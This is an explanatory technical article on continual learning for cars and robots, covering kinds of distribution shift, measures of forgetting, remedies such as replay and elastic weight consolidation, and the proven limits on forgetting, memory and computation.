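# Continual learning on changing data: what can be guaranteed for cars and robots that keep learning

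## What would it mean to guarantee the performance of a machine that keeps learning?

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies models that keep learning as new data arrive. In most machine learning, engineers train a model once on a fixed dataset and assume that the data it meets in use will come from the same unchanging source. That assumption rarely holds for cars and robots. Weather and traffic vary, cameras age, joints wear out, and owners take the machine to places where nobody collected data. A model that stays fixed becomes less accurate as conditions change, but one that trains on the new data may lose abilities it had before. A guarantee is a proven limit on how much either problem can reduce performance, and it always depends on assumptions about how the world may change.

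In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) imagine a car whose pedestrian detector has to work in several distant places, although engineers can drive it in only one place at a time. They drive until the detector does well there, ship the car to the next place, train again, and perhaps return later. The task is always to find pedestrians, but a city, a forest and a desert produce very different images. The difficulty is knowing whether the detector will still work in all of these places at the end.

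The images from this car form a data stream, meaning data that arrive in sequence and cannot all be kept or revisited by the learner. Each item is a pair (x, y), where x is the input, here an image, and y is the correct answer, or label. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) treat the pair at each moment t as a draw from that moment's probability distribution P(x, y). A stream is non-stationary if this distribution changes over time. A task is a stretch of the stream with one set of conditions, such as one city. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) assume that examples within a task are independent draws from one distribution, which changes when the task changes. Much of the theory starts from this assumption, although data from real roads are less orderly.

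### What can change, and how fast

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model trained on and the data it now receives. The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y factors as P(x)·P(y|x) or P(y)·P(x|y), and in each standard kind of shift, one factor changes while the other stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relationship between input and answer, P(y|x), stays the same. Barboza and colleagues give the example of a car detector trained only on images from sunny days. Snow changes the images but not what counts as a car. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) adds the example of a vision model trained in daylight and used at night, and points out that the machine itself may also cause the shift, for instance through a blurred camera or a vibrating sensor mount.

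Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, P(y), while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Steering data consist mostly of driving straight ahead, so *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) simulates label shift by removing some of the near-zero steering angles and adding sharp turns. Label shift changes the right conclusion for ambiguous inputs. Suppose a blurred upright shape appears in 80% of the frames that contain a pedestrian and in 10% of those that do not. Downtown, where half of all frames contain a pedestrian, a frame with this shape contains one with probability 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%. On a country road, where one frame in twenty contains a pedestrian, the probability is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%, even though pedestrians look the same in both places.

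Concept shift is a change in P(y|x) where the link itself has altered, so that the same input calls for a different answer. Robots meet it when their bodies change. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, remove a leg from a simulated running robot, after which the old motor commands no longer produce the old movement. (Usage varies. Barboza and colleagues keep "distributional shift" for this kind alone, while Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, uses "distribution shift" for any difference between training and test data.)

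The distinction matters because a car on the road usually receives inputs without the correct answers, such as labels marking the pedestrians. Tasche notes that meaningful prediction of the new labels is then not feasible without some assumption about the nature of the shift. Barboza and colleagues prove that if the mechanism behind the answer changes, and the answer does not influence any of the inputs, then P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. A monitor that checks only the inputs would miss this kind of concept shift. Covariate shift is easier to detect, and one common approach to it reweights the old examples to resemble the new conditions. This requires that the new conditions include nothing to which the old data gave probability zero, so examples from sunny days alone cannot be reweighted to represent snow. Tasche adopts this assumption and calls it "rather strong".

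Real shifts tend to combine these kinds. In the driving dataset behind *Forecasting the Past* (2026), the test set includes cities absent from training (Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv) as well as rain, sleet and snow. Knowing that a shift exists also does not show how much harm it does. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish traffic scenarios from different weeks of road testing. The classifier was right 53.4% of the time, so the weeks differed slightly but detectably. The paper cautions that such a shift need not affect every performance measure equally.

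Changes also differ in their timing. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes sudden change at a definite moment, gradual change in which the new conditions become more and more common, incremental change through intermediate states with no clear border, and recurrent change in which old conditions come back. A car that crosses a national border meets sudden change, and a car with wearing brakes meets incremental change. Evron and colleagues give an example of recurrent change, a pedestrian detector that trains repeatedly through morning, noon, evening and night. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) argued that no one can design an adaptation strategy without assuming something about the type of change. Coursey and colleagues, for example, assume abrupt changes whose timing the learner knows. A method built on that assumption has no obvious point at which to start adapting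 when a joint wears down over a year.

### Measuring what a model has lost

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. The idea came from cognitive science. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a neural network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered all of them correctly, and then on 17 problems involving the number two. After one round of training on the second set, the network could no longer answer the first. Performance fell even on 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets. This happens because tasks share weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and training on a new task changes those weights to fit that task.

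To put a number on the loss, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test the model on every task after it finishes each one. Write $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task j after training up to task i. Here is an invented table for a detector that learns in three cities:

| After training in | Accuracy in city A | Accuracy in city B | Accuracy in city C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City A | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| City B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
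| City C | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Backward transfer compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the accuracy just after training on it. For T tasks,

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right).$$

The change is 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10 for city A and 0.84 − 0.90 = −0.06 for city B, so backward transfer, the average of the two, is −0.08. A negative value means that later training reduced average performance on the cities learned earlier.

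Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, objected that this formula ignores what happened in between. Their measure of forgetting takes the best accuracy the model ever had on the task before the latest round of training:

$$f_j = \max_{l<T} R_{l,j} - R_{T,j}, \qquad F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1} f_j.$$

Training in city B had raised accuracy in city A to 0.88, so forgetting for A is 0.88 − 0.70 = 0.18. For B it is 0.06, and the average is 0.12. The detector has lost 8 points by one measure and 12 by the other. The second seems fairer for a system in service, since users had been using the 0.88 version. Chaudhry and colleagues also measure the opposite failure, "intransigence", which is the accuracy gap on the newest task between a reference model with access to all the data and the continual learner. If the reference reached 0.95 in city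 C, the intransigence there would be 0.03.

Both averages can hide forgetting, because a ten-point gain in one city cancels a ten-point drop in another. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Forgetting Is Everywhere* that the usual metrics mix helpful backward transfer with real loss of knowledge. Papers also use the same name for different measures. *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026), on heart ultrasound, keeps the 2017 formula for backward transfer, but its "forward transfer" is plain accuracy on tasks not yet learned, whereas Lopez-Paz and Ranzato subtract the accuracy of an untrained network. In the theory of Evron and colleagues, forgetting is the average loss (the size of the errors) on the tasks so far. This amounts to a before-and-after comparison only because their model fits each task perfectly when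 it learns it, so any later error on that task is forgetting.

### Three families of remedy

Replay mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into the training on a new one. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library of 19 methods, describes replay as still at the forefront of research. Its drawback is the storage it needs. A memory of fixed size M has room for only M/T examples from each of T tasks, and a memory that keeps a fixed number of examples per task grows with every new task.

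Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use the stored examples to constrain training. Before each step, their method computes the direction in which the new example would push the weights, and the direction that would reduce the loss on the stored examples from each earlier task. If the angle between the new direction and any of the old ones exceeds 90 degrees, the method replaces the step with the nearest one that conflicts with none of them. On 20 tasks of rotated handwritten digits, with five passes over each task, plain sequential training ended at an average accuracy of 0.43 and a backward transfer of −0.40. The constrained method reached 0.89 and −0.02, level with a network that trained on all the tasks shuffled together. This is strong evidence that a small memory can prevent most forgetting, at least on digits. It isn't a guarantee, because the constraint reliably protects an earlier task only if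 the steps are small enough that the loss is nearly linear and the stored examples represent that task well.

The examples a model keeps in memory can also become outdated. Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, illustrate this with a class of kittens that grow into cats. A buffer full of kitten examples keeps pulling the model towards what the class used to look like. Their method tests for such drift, deletes the affected class's old examples and replaces them with a few new ones, which somebody has to label.

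The next family needs no stored data. It penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Its best-known member is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After task A has left the weights at $\theta^*_A$, training on task B minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2.$$

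The first term is the loss on the new task. The second penalizes moving each weight away from its old value. λ sets how much the old task counts overall, and $F_i$, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the model's output on task A depends on weight i. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the penalty if its $F_i$ is 10 but only 0.0125 if its $F_i$ is 0.1, so training on B mostly changes weights that matter little for A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed why the strength of the penalty has to vary between weights. When they used the same strength for every weight, the network retained task A fairly well but could not learn B properly.

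A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC reduces forgetting considerably but makes learning new tasks slightly harder. EWC did less well in the rotated-digit comparison above, ending at 0.61 with a backward transfer of −0.11, though the inventors of the rival method ran that test. *SPARS* (2026) points out that the formula treats each weight's importance separately. The formula also approximates the loss on task A only near the old solution. Chaudhry and colleagues found that the gradients used to compute $F_i$ are almost zero at a well-fitted solution, so the penalty can be too weak to hold the weights in place. Even a strong penalty only resists changes to the weights, so the formula puts no upper limit on the loss on task A.

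Parameter isolation prevents forgetting. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) describes these methods as giving each task separate capacity and growing the network when necessary. If the weights that serve city A never change, neither do the outputs for city A, and proving this requires no statistics. But the system has to know that it is in city A, and knowing this can make the problem much easier. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a network that learns the ten digits in pairs. It chooses between two answers if it is told the pair at test time, and among ten if it isn't. Frozen weights also can't adapt to changes in city A, which is roughly why Ashrafee and colleagues leave these methods aside.

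It is unclear how much of this machinery a given model needs, because *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that large robot models with extensive prior training forget less than expected.

### Learning on board and learning between releases

A machine can learn on board, changing its weights while it operates. Engineers have done a version of this for decades with adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own parameters to compensate for changed dynamics. Coursey and colleagues credit the approach with provably optimal control in applications such as quadrotors. Traditional versions need a known model structure. Newer versions that don't need one have no mechanism for remembering earlier dynamics, so they typically have to relearn them when they return. Test-time adaptation is a related idea for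 neural networks. Ashrafee and colleagues describe it as rapid adjustment to current inputs, often without labels, rather than a lasting change to what the model has learned.

The other route is offline retraining. Machines collect data, engineers train a new version elsewhere, and the operator installs it as a release. The engineers have to choose how to train it. *RECALL* (2026), for example, fine-tunes a robot model on newly collected data alone, on mixtures with all or some of the old data, and with an EWC penalty. Hodge and colleagues describe a process for safety-critical systems in which independent testers verify the trained model against written requirements. If it fails, the developers go back to collect data or redefine the requirements. After release, a monitor checks whether the design assumptions still hold.

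Sanati and colleagues count a system as learning on board only if its predictions for given inputs change during operation. A system that stores data in memory buffers or updates counters without changing those predictions is only running.

Whether a machine is retrained offline or learns on board determines when a guarantee can apply. With offline retraining, engineers can compare one finished candidate with the deployed checkpoint, the version now in service, and can in principle prove something about the candidate before anyone drives with it. Between releases, however, the model does not adapt to changes in the world. A machine that learns on board reacts sooner but passes through many weight settings that nobody has examined. A guarantee then has to cover the whole learning procedure or come from a separate safety filter, a controller that changes the learned controller's action when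 that action would take the machine out of a safe set.

### Four promises

"Guaranteed performance" can mean at least four things, each with its own quantity to bound and its own assumptions.

| Promise | Quantity to bound | Typical assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old skills are kept | Drop in performance on each earlier task | Old conditions have not changed, and stored data or weights represent them |
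| Change is tracked | Dynamic regret: total loss minus that of the best choice at each moment | The environment changes only so much, or so often |
| Error rates are controlled | Share of predictions that miss the truth | A known relation between old and new data, or true answers that arrive later |
| Physical limits are respected | Speed, force, distance to obstacles | A model of the machine's motion with bounded error |

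How a guarantee is worded matters as much as what it covers. Coursey and colleagues count skills as kept if, on every earlier task and from every starting state, the expected reward is no more than a tolerance ε below what the best policy for that task achieved. They express physical limits with a constrained Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions in which reward is maximised while expected cost stays under a limit. Their running robot incurs a cost whenever it exceeds about 3.2 metres per second. Because the limit applies to expected cost, a policy can satisfy it and still sometimes run too fast. That may be tolerable for a speed target in a simulator, but much less so for the distance to a pedestrian.

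A learner can remember every old task and still do badly on each new one when it arrives. Evron and colleagues point to tasks that have nothing in common. If a model has a hundred weights and each of a hundred tasks depends on a different weight, the model is wrong about every task at first, then fits it and never changes that weight again, so it forgets nothing. The reverse also happens. If tasks change in tiny steps, the model is nearly right about each new one, but over a long sequence the steps can add up until it fails on almost everything it learned early on. Evron and colleagues construct such a sequence, in which regret vanishes while forgetting approaches its maximum.

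Error control is also a separate guarantee. Conformal prediction, a method that turns predictions into sets which contain the truth at a chosen rate, could meet its target with sets so wide that a planner cannot use them. A system with a 1% error rate over all driving could also make nearly all its errors at night. The rate applies only under stated conditions. Hodge and colleagues stress that safety claims hold only inside the operational design domain, the environment for which the designers specified the system, so a claim about a traffic-sign reader for European roads does not extend to Chinese signs. Respecting physical limits does not show that a robot has any skills, since a robot standing still on a level floor respects most of them.

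Experiments so far suggest that meeting all these goals at once is hard outside contrived cases too. Coursey and colleagues tested methods from safe learning, continual learning and combinations of the two on simulated robots, and found that existing methods generally fail to both respect the safety limits and avoid forgetting. The problem was easier than it would be on a road, because the learner knew about the task changes and the limits applied only on average.

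Sometimes no method can learn a new task without losing an old skill. Evron and colleagues assume that a single setting of the weights fits every task. This is reasonable for recognizing pedestrians, because what counts as a pedestrian doesn't change from place to place. It is less reasonable for a car that moves from France to Britain, where the same view of an empty road requires driving in the other lane. One model can serve both countries only if its input shows which country it is in. And if the old conditions are gone for good, as when a city rebuilds a junction, keeping the old skill is a mistake. Somebody therefore has to decide which old conditions might come back before anyone can prove that old skills survive an update.

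## How bad can forgetting get in the worst case?

If tasks can arrive in any order, a model can forget almost everything it learned from earlier tasks, even if it could fit all of them at once. The clearest proof is for linear models, because each round of training them has a simple geometric meaning. Evron and colleagues analysed a linear model that keeps no old data and does nothing to protect old skills.

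### Training as projection

A linear model predicts w·x, a weighted sum of d input numbers, where w is the list of d weights. Task t has a matrix $X_t$, whose rows are the example inputs, and a list $y_t$ of correct answers. No single task determines all the weights, so infinitely many weight settings fit each task perfectly. These settings form the task's solution space, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat surface in the space of all weight settings.

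Training on task t starts from the weights $w_{t-1}$ that the previous task left behind and follows the gradient of the squared error until the error is zero. This gradient is always a combination of the task's own inputs, so training never moves the weights in directions that the task's data do not touch. It ends at the point of the solution space closest to where it started, which makes it a projection. If w* is a weight setting that fits all the tasks, and the matrix $P_t$ projects onto the directions of task t's solution space, then

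$$w_t - w^* = P_t\,(w_{t-1} - w^*).$$

Forgetting after k tasks is the average squared error of the final weights on all the tasks seen:

$$F(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\left\|X_t(w_k - w^*)\right\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\left\|(I-P_t)(w_k - w^*)\right\|^2.$$

The right-hand side is the average squared distance, or residual, from the final weights to the solution spaces of those tasks. The inequality holds if the data are scaled so that no $X_t$ lengthens a vector, and in the worst case the two sides are equal. If w* also has length at most 1 and training starts from zero weights, forgetting lies between 0 and 1.

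Each update projects the weights onto the new task's solution space. By Pythagoras, this reduces the squared distance to w* by exactly the squared distance between the old weights and that space. The squared distance to w* starts at 1 or less, so the losses on each new task, measured just before the model trains on it, add up to at most 1 over the whole sequence, whatever the order. This bound applies only to new tasks, and the model can still do badly on old ones.

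### Two tasks in the plane

Suppose the model has two weights and each task has one example. The solution spaces are then two lines that cross at w*, at an angle θ. The worst starting point lies on the first line at distance 1 from w*, because learning the first task then doesn't shorten the error at all. Projecting onto the second line shortens the error to cos θ. From there, the distance back to the first line is sin θ cos θ. The second task has no error, so the average over the two is

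$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\sin^2\theta\,\cos^2\theta.$$

Forgetting peaks at 0.125, when the lines meet at 45 degrees. It is small when the lines are almost parallel, because the second task hardly moves the weights. It is also small when they are almost perpendicular, because the second task moves the weights a long way but leaves them close to w*, which fits both tasks. Evron and colleagues prove more generally that, for two tasks with many weights, forgetting is zero for every possible set of answers only if every angle between the two solution spaces is 0 or 90 degrees.

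Now let the learner go through the pair again and again. After k steps, or k/2 passes, forgetting is $\frac{1}{2}(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}\sin^2\theta$.

| Angle between the lines | Forgetting after one pass | Forgetting after ten passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5° | 0.0038 | 0.0033 |
| 13° | 0.024 | 0.0094 |
| 45° | 0.125 | 0.0000005 |
| 80° | 0.015 | practically 0 |

Ten passes nearly eliminate forgetting when the tasks are 45 degrees apart but barely change it at 5 degrees. After ten passes, forgetting is worst at about 13 degrees, and this angle keeps shrinking with further passes. Similar tasks therefore cause fairly little forgetting on a single visit, but that forgetting falls slowly when the learner revisits them. An earlier analysis had concluded that more similar tasks are generally riskier, which Evron and colleagues attribute to a looser bound.

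At 5 degrees, the weights after ten passes are still 93% of their original distance from w*, although the loss is only 0.003. A model can do well on everything it has seen while remaining far from the ideal weights. This is why limits on forgetting can hold for all data even though the weights can approach w* arbitrarily slowly.

### Any order, a fixed cycle, a random order

With k tasks, each seen once, worst-case forgetting approaches its maximum of 1 as k grows, with a gap of at most order 1/√k. A simplified version of the construction fits in the plane. The error starts with length 1 along the first task's solution line, and each new task rotates the line by one degree. Training on a new task projects the error onto its line, which multiplies the error's length by cos 1°, or 0.99985. After 90 such tasks, the error has 98.6% of its original length but is at right angles to the first line,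 so the squared error on the first task is 0.97. If a thousand tasks that share the first line come before the rotation, average forgetting over all 1,090 tasks is 0.93.

Before each update in this sequence, the loss on the incoming task was at most 0.0003. An engineer who tracked only the loss on new data would have seen no sign of a problem. The example is artificial, but an ageing camera produces roughly this kind of slow drift.

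Repetition rules out this outcome. If T tasks come round in a fixed cycle, Evron and colleagues show that forgetting after k steps is at most

$$T^2\cdot\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}},\,\frac{d}{k}\right),$$

once the learner has completed more than T cycles. Every old task is also a future task here, so the budget for losses on new tasks eventually limits the losses on old ones. The limit can take a long time to become useful. For a detector that trains through morning, noon, evening and night, T is 4, and the part without d falls to 0.1 only after 25,600 steps, or more than 17 years of daily cycles. In 2023 William Swartworth and colleagues improved the bound to order T²/m after m cycles. If the constant in front were 1, the same detector would get there in 160 days. Some cycles do cause forgetting of order T²/k, which is T/m, so the 2023 result left a gap of a factor T between the upper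 bound and the worst known case. In 2026 Runbo Yu and Jelena Diakonikolas obtained tight bounds for solving linear equations one at a time in a fixed cycle, which corresponds to tasks with one example each.

Random order works better still. If each task is drawn independently from a fixed collection, the 2022 analysis bounds the expected forgetting by about 9d/k, which is too loose to be useful for a model with millions of weights. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2026) removed the dependence on d and proved a rate of order $k^{-1/4}$. It also proved a rate of order $T^{-1/4}$ for a single pass through T tasks in shuffled order, so randomness helps even when no task repeats.

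Others have since overtaken that rate. Fitting one example at a time in this way is the Kaczmarz method for solving linear equations, which dates from 1937, and results on either problem carry over to the other. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*, reached $k^{-3/4}$ in April. Two months later came the optimal rate of 1/k, in Dereziński and Dong (2026), *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*. Gemini Deep Think and ChatGPT Pro found that proof between them: Gemini spotted a connection to operator theory but backed it with a theorem that doesn't exist, and ChatGPT then supplied an argument that works. In October Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, gave a simpler proof and an explicit limit on expected forgetting,

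$$\mathbb{E}[F(k)] \le \frac{10\,R^2\,\|w^*\|^2}{k},$$

where R is the most that any $X_t$ can lengthen a vector, and the loss is half the squared error. With R and the length of w* both equal to 1, a thousand random tasks bring expected forgetting down to 0.01. The rate of $k^{-1/4}$ on its own would have asked for about a hundred million.

In the rotating example, forgetting builds up because each line is so close to the one before. Putting the 90 lines in random order helps because consecutive lines then differ by 30 degrees on average. A projection at 30 degrees removes a quarter of the squared error, so after about twenty tasks almost no error is left to cause forgetting.

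The general argument relies on independent draws being interchangeable. Leaving any one task out of k + 1 random tasks gives k tasks that are statistically the same as any other k random tasks, so the expected effect of learning one more task equals the average effect of leaving one out. Dereziński and Dong show that the effects of all these omissions add up to at most 3 times the squared length of the starting error, so their average is at most 3/(k + 1) times that squared length. This limits the loss on a fresh task, and a similar limit holds for old tasks because they came from the same collection.

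A car's route is not random in this way. A car that spends Monday in Lyon will probably be there on Tuesday, and autumn turns into winter gradually. Consecutive tasks are therefore similar, and the same similarity made the error persist in the worst-case sequence. A commuter's week is closer to a cycle. Engineers who choose where to send a test fleet could randomise the order of cities, and Evron and colleagues mention active ordering as a possible strategy. But a company that has kept the data from every city doesn't need the theorem, because it can usually train on all the data together.

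### What the bounds take for granted

All of these upper bounds assume that one weight setting fits every task perfectly. Evron and colleagues consider this reasonable for models with far more weights than data, and for data without noise. Without a shared solution, the projection argument fails because there is no w* to approach, and repeating the tasks cannot make a model fit ones that contradict each other. The analysis also assumes that training on each task runs until the error is zero. Neural networks need separate proofs because training them is not a projection, even when a shared solution exists.

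The random-order result limits expected forgetting, which is an average over all possible random task orders. If expected forgetting is at most 0.001, which takes 10,000 tasks, the probability of forgetting 0.01 or more is at most 10%. When the mean loss over a thousand tasks is 0.01, the bound also does not rule out a complete loss of 20 of them.

### How much must a learner remember?

A learner that protects its old skills can do better than plain training. According to *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023), a penalty based on the Fisher information, like that of elastic weight consolidation, prevents forgetting in linear regression but not in linear classification. Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues point out in *Replay can provably increase forgetting* (2025) that, for a model with d weights, the matrix behind this penalty takes memory of order d², about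 as much as storing d examples. For ten million weights, that would be a hundred trillion numbers.

Some such price seems unavoidable. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, consider a learner that meets k tasks in sequence. During each task it may draw as many examples as it likes, but it takes only a limited number of bits on to the next. At the end, with 99% probability, it has to make errors on at most a share ε of the cases in every task. Some single rule from a known class fits all the tasks. Chen and colleagues prove that for some classes the memory has to be of order

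$$\frac{k\,d\,b}{\varepsilon}\ \text{bits},$$

where d here measures the richness of the class (its VC dimension, up to a constant) and b is the number of bits in one input. A single rule takes only about d·b bits to write down, so the learner gets no discount for learning many tasks rather than one.

A story about a robot illustrates the idea of the proof. The robot visits k buildings, each with d corridors, and each corridor has kd doors. It sees one open door in every corridor. It knows that every door is open in all the buildings but one, and that the exceptional building has only one open door per corridor. The last task reveals which building is exceptional and shows the robot half of its locked doors. A tester then points at a door in that building, either an open one or one of the locked ones the robot has just seen, and asks whether it is open.

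The correct rule is short, since it names one building and one door per corridor. But the robot couldn't know in advance which building would matter, so it had to remember either some information about the open door in all kd corridors or the long list of locked doors, which takes just as much memory. Chen and colleagues make this precise with three people who pass messages. Alice runs the learner on the first k tasks and hands its memory to Bob, who runs it on the last task and hands the memory to Charlie, who answers the tester. Any learner with a small memory would give them short messages, and the proof shows that short messages fail. Without Charlie, Bob could patch Alice's rule with a list of all his own examples, and the list wouldn't count toward the length of any message. The full proof replaces doors with points on lines in a finite grid, which raises the memory needed for each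 item to order b bits.

The learner needs less memory if it can go through the whole sequence several times. With c passes, an algorithm by Chen and colleagues needs memory of about $(k/\varepsilon)^{2/c}\,d\,b$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a hundred tasks and an error of 1%, k/ε is 10,000. One pass takes about 10,000 times d·b, four passes about 100 times, and eight passes about 10 times. The algorithm is a form of boosting, which trains several simple rules, gives more weight to examples that the earlier rules got wrong, and combines the rules by voting. The combined rule is usually not in the original class, and the savings depend on this. A learner that has to answer with a rule from the class still needs memory of order $k\,d\,b/(c^3\varepsilon)$, up to logarithmic factors, which falls far more slowly as passes are added. Chen and colleagues remark that revisiting similar environments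 may be routine in robotics and autonomous driving, but their algorithm needs the same tasks to return unchanged.

### How hard is the computation?

Even a learner with enough memory has to find suitable weights. *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) describes each task by the set of weight settings that perform acceptably on it, for example those with an average error below some limit. An optimal learner, as the paper defines it, always has a setting that performs acceptably on every task so far, whatever sequence of tasks arises.

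When a new task arrives, such a learner may need to know more than one setting that fits the past tasks. In the two-task plane, the only setting that fits both tasks is the point where the lines cross. A learner that kept just one point on the first line can't find the crossing, because it no longer knows the line's direction. Knoblauch and colleagues call the general requirement "perfect memory". They treat two weight settings as equivalent if no possible task could fit one but not the other. The learner must be able to reconstruct at least one setting from every equivalent group that the past tasks have not ruled out, since that group might be the only one that fits the next task. It need not keep every image, as long as it loses nothing that could matter later. The proof assumes the possible tasks are varied enough to single out any such group.

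The hardness result follows from the same picture, because finding a point common to two sets is at least as hard as deciding whether they have one. For sufficiently complicated sets, that decision is NP-complete, so the learner's problem is NP-hard. This means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Knoblauch and colleagues argue that this applies even to a linear model that has to predict every example to within a fixed error. That seems too strong, because each example contributes two linear inequalities, and a learner that has kept them all can find a common solution quickly by linear programming. How hard it is to intersect the sets of acceptable solutions depends on the form in which the learner stores them. The claim is more convincing for neural networks, where these sets have far more complicated shapes. But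 fitting a network to even one task can be NP-hard, so part of the difficulty doesn't come from learning tasks in sequence.

The theorems rule out a method with a small fixed memory that never forgets, whatever the tasks, but they do not rule out good performance on ordinary streams. In the memory proof, the buildings share nothing that would help the robot compress what it saw, whereas pedestrians in Lyon look much like pedestrians in Leeds. The NP-hardness result concerns the worst sequence in a very broad collection. Knoblauch and colleagues note that many NP-hard problems have fast approximate methods with guarantees, though nobody had derived one for continual learning when they wrote. Linear growth in memory may also be practical. Storing a thousand one-megabyte frames from each of a thousand cities takes a terabyte, which is little for a car company, though privacy rules may forbid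 keeping them.

### When replay makes forgetting worse

Knoblauch and colleagues use perfect memory to explain why replay tends to beat penalties in benchmark comparisons, since stored examples approximate a full record of the past. However, Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove that storing another example does not always help, even in the benign case of a linear model with noise-free data and a single setting of the weights that fits all the tasks.

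A model with three weights is enough to show the effect. The first task has two examples, with inputs (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and (0, 1, 0). Suppose that after the model learns this task, its weights differ from w* by (1, 0, −2). It gets the first example right because the errors in the first and third weights cancel (2/3 − 2/3 = 0), and the second because that example uses only the second weight, which is correct. The second task has one example, with input (1, 0, 0), so learning it corrects the first weight.

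- **No replay.** The remaining error is (0, 0, −2). The prediction for the first old example is now off by 2/3, and the total squared error on the old task is 0.44.
- **Replay of the first old example.** The closest weights that fit both this example and the new one leave an error of (0, 0.8, −1.6). The replayed example is right again, but the other old example is off by 0.8, and the squared error rises to 0.64.
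- **Replay of both old examples.** All three weights are now correct, and nothing is forgotten.

Training moved the second weight to keep the replayed example right. Plain training would have left that weight alone, and the other old example depended on it. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues call this interference between samples of the same task. It does no harm while the learner trains on the whole task, because the learner can go back and forth between the examples until all of them fit, but it matters once the learner revisits only some of them.

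Replay can increase forgetting in both the worst case and the average case. In the worst-case proof, an adversary chooses which examples go into memory. For some task sequences, forgetting would fade as tasks accumulate without replay, but it remains catastrophic when the learner replays the adversary's choices. All the examples have the same length, so the effect does not depend on a few outsized ones. In the average-case proof, each task is a subspace from which examples are drawn at random, the learner replays a random selection of them, and the test uses fresh examples from the old tasks. For certain angles between the subspaces, replay still increases forgetting on average, and this can happen even when the tasks are close to each other.

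The result applies when the memory holds too few examples to determine the old task. With d weights, d independent examples always suffice, and forgetting then disappears. The theorems do not establish how often the harmful arrangements occur in practice, but Mahdaviyeh and colleagues found the same behaviour in neural networks, including on a simple sequence of handwritten-digit tasks where replay increased forgetting. They also found that the benefit of replay varied considerably with the choice of examples.

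*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that a model that replays all its old data can still forget an early task if the accumulated noise of later tasks outweighs that task's signal. Learning the tasks with the strongest signal first can prevent this. By contrast, *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a small transformer on addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn, and replay removed forgetting entirely, even though the model generated all the old examples itself.

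When a pedestrian detector replays a few stored frames from each city, a perfect score on those frames is therefore weak evidence that it can still detect pedestrians in those cities. Engineers have to test the updated detector on other frames from the same cities.

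## Can forgetting be bounded for real neural networks?

Researchers have proved upper limits on forgetting for neural networks, but the limits published so far guarantee little for a network as large as a car's pedestrian detector. They either assume conditions that nobody can check on such a network or exceed the worst possible loss. They are more useful for explaining what increases or reduces forgetting.

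The projection argument for linear models applies only partly to deep networks. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) extends it to networks in which multiplying all the weights by one number multiplies the output by a power of that number, such as networks with ReLU activations and no bias terms. If the training objective includes a very weak penalty on the weights, learning a task amounts to a projection onto the task's margin set, the weight settings that classify all its training examples correctly with some room to spare. A linear classifier's margin sets are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a set stays inside it. A network's margin sets can consist of separate pieces, and convergence from an arbitrary starting point then generally fails.

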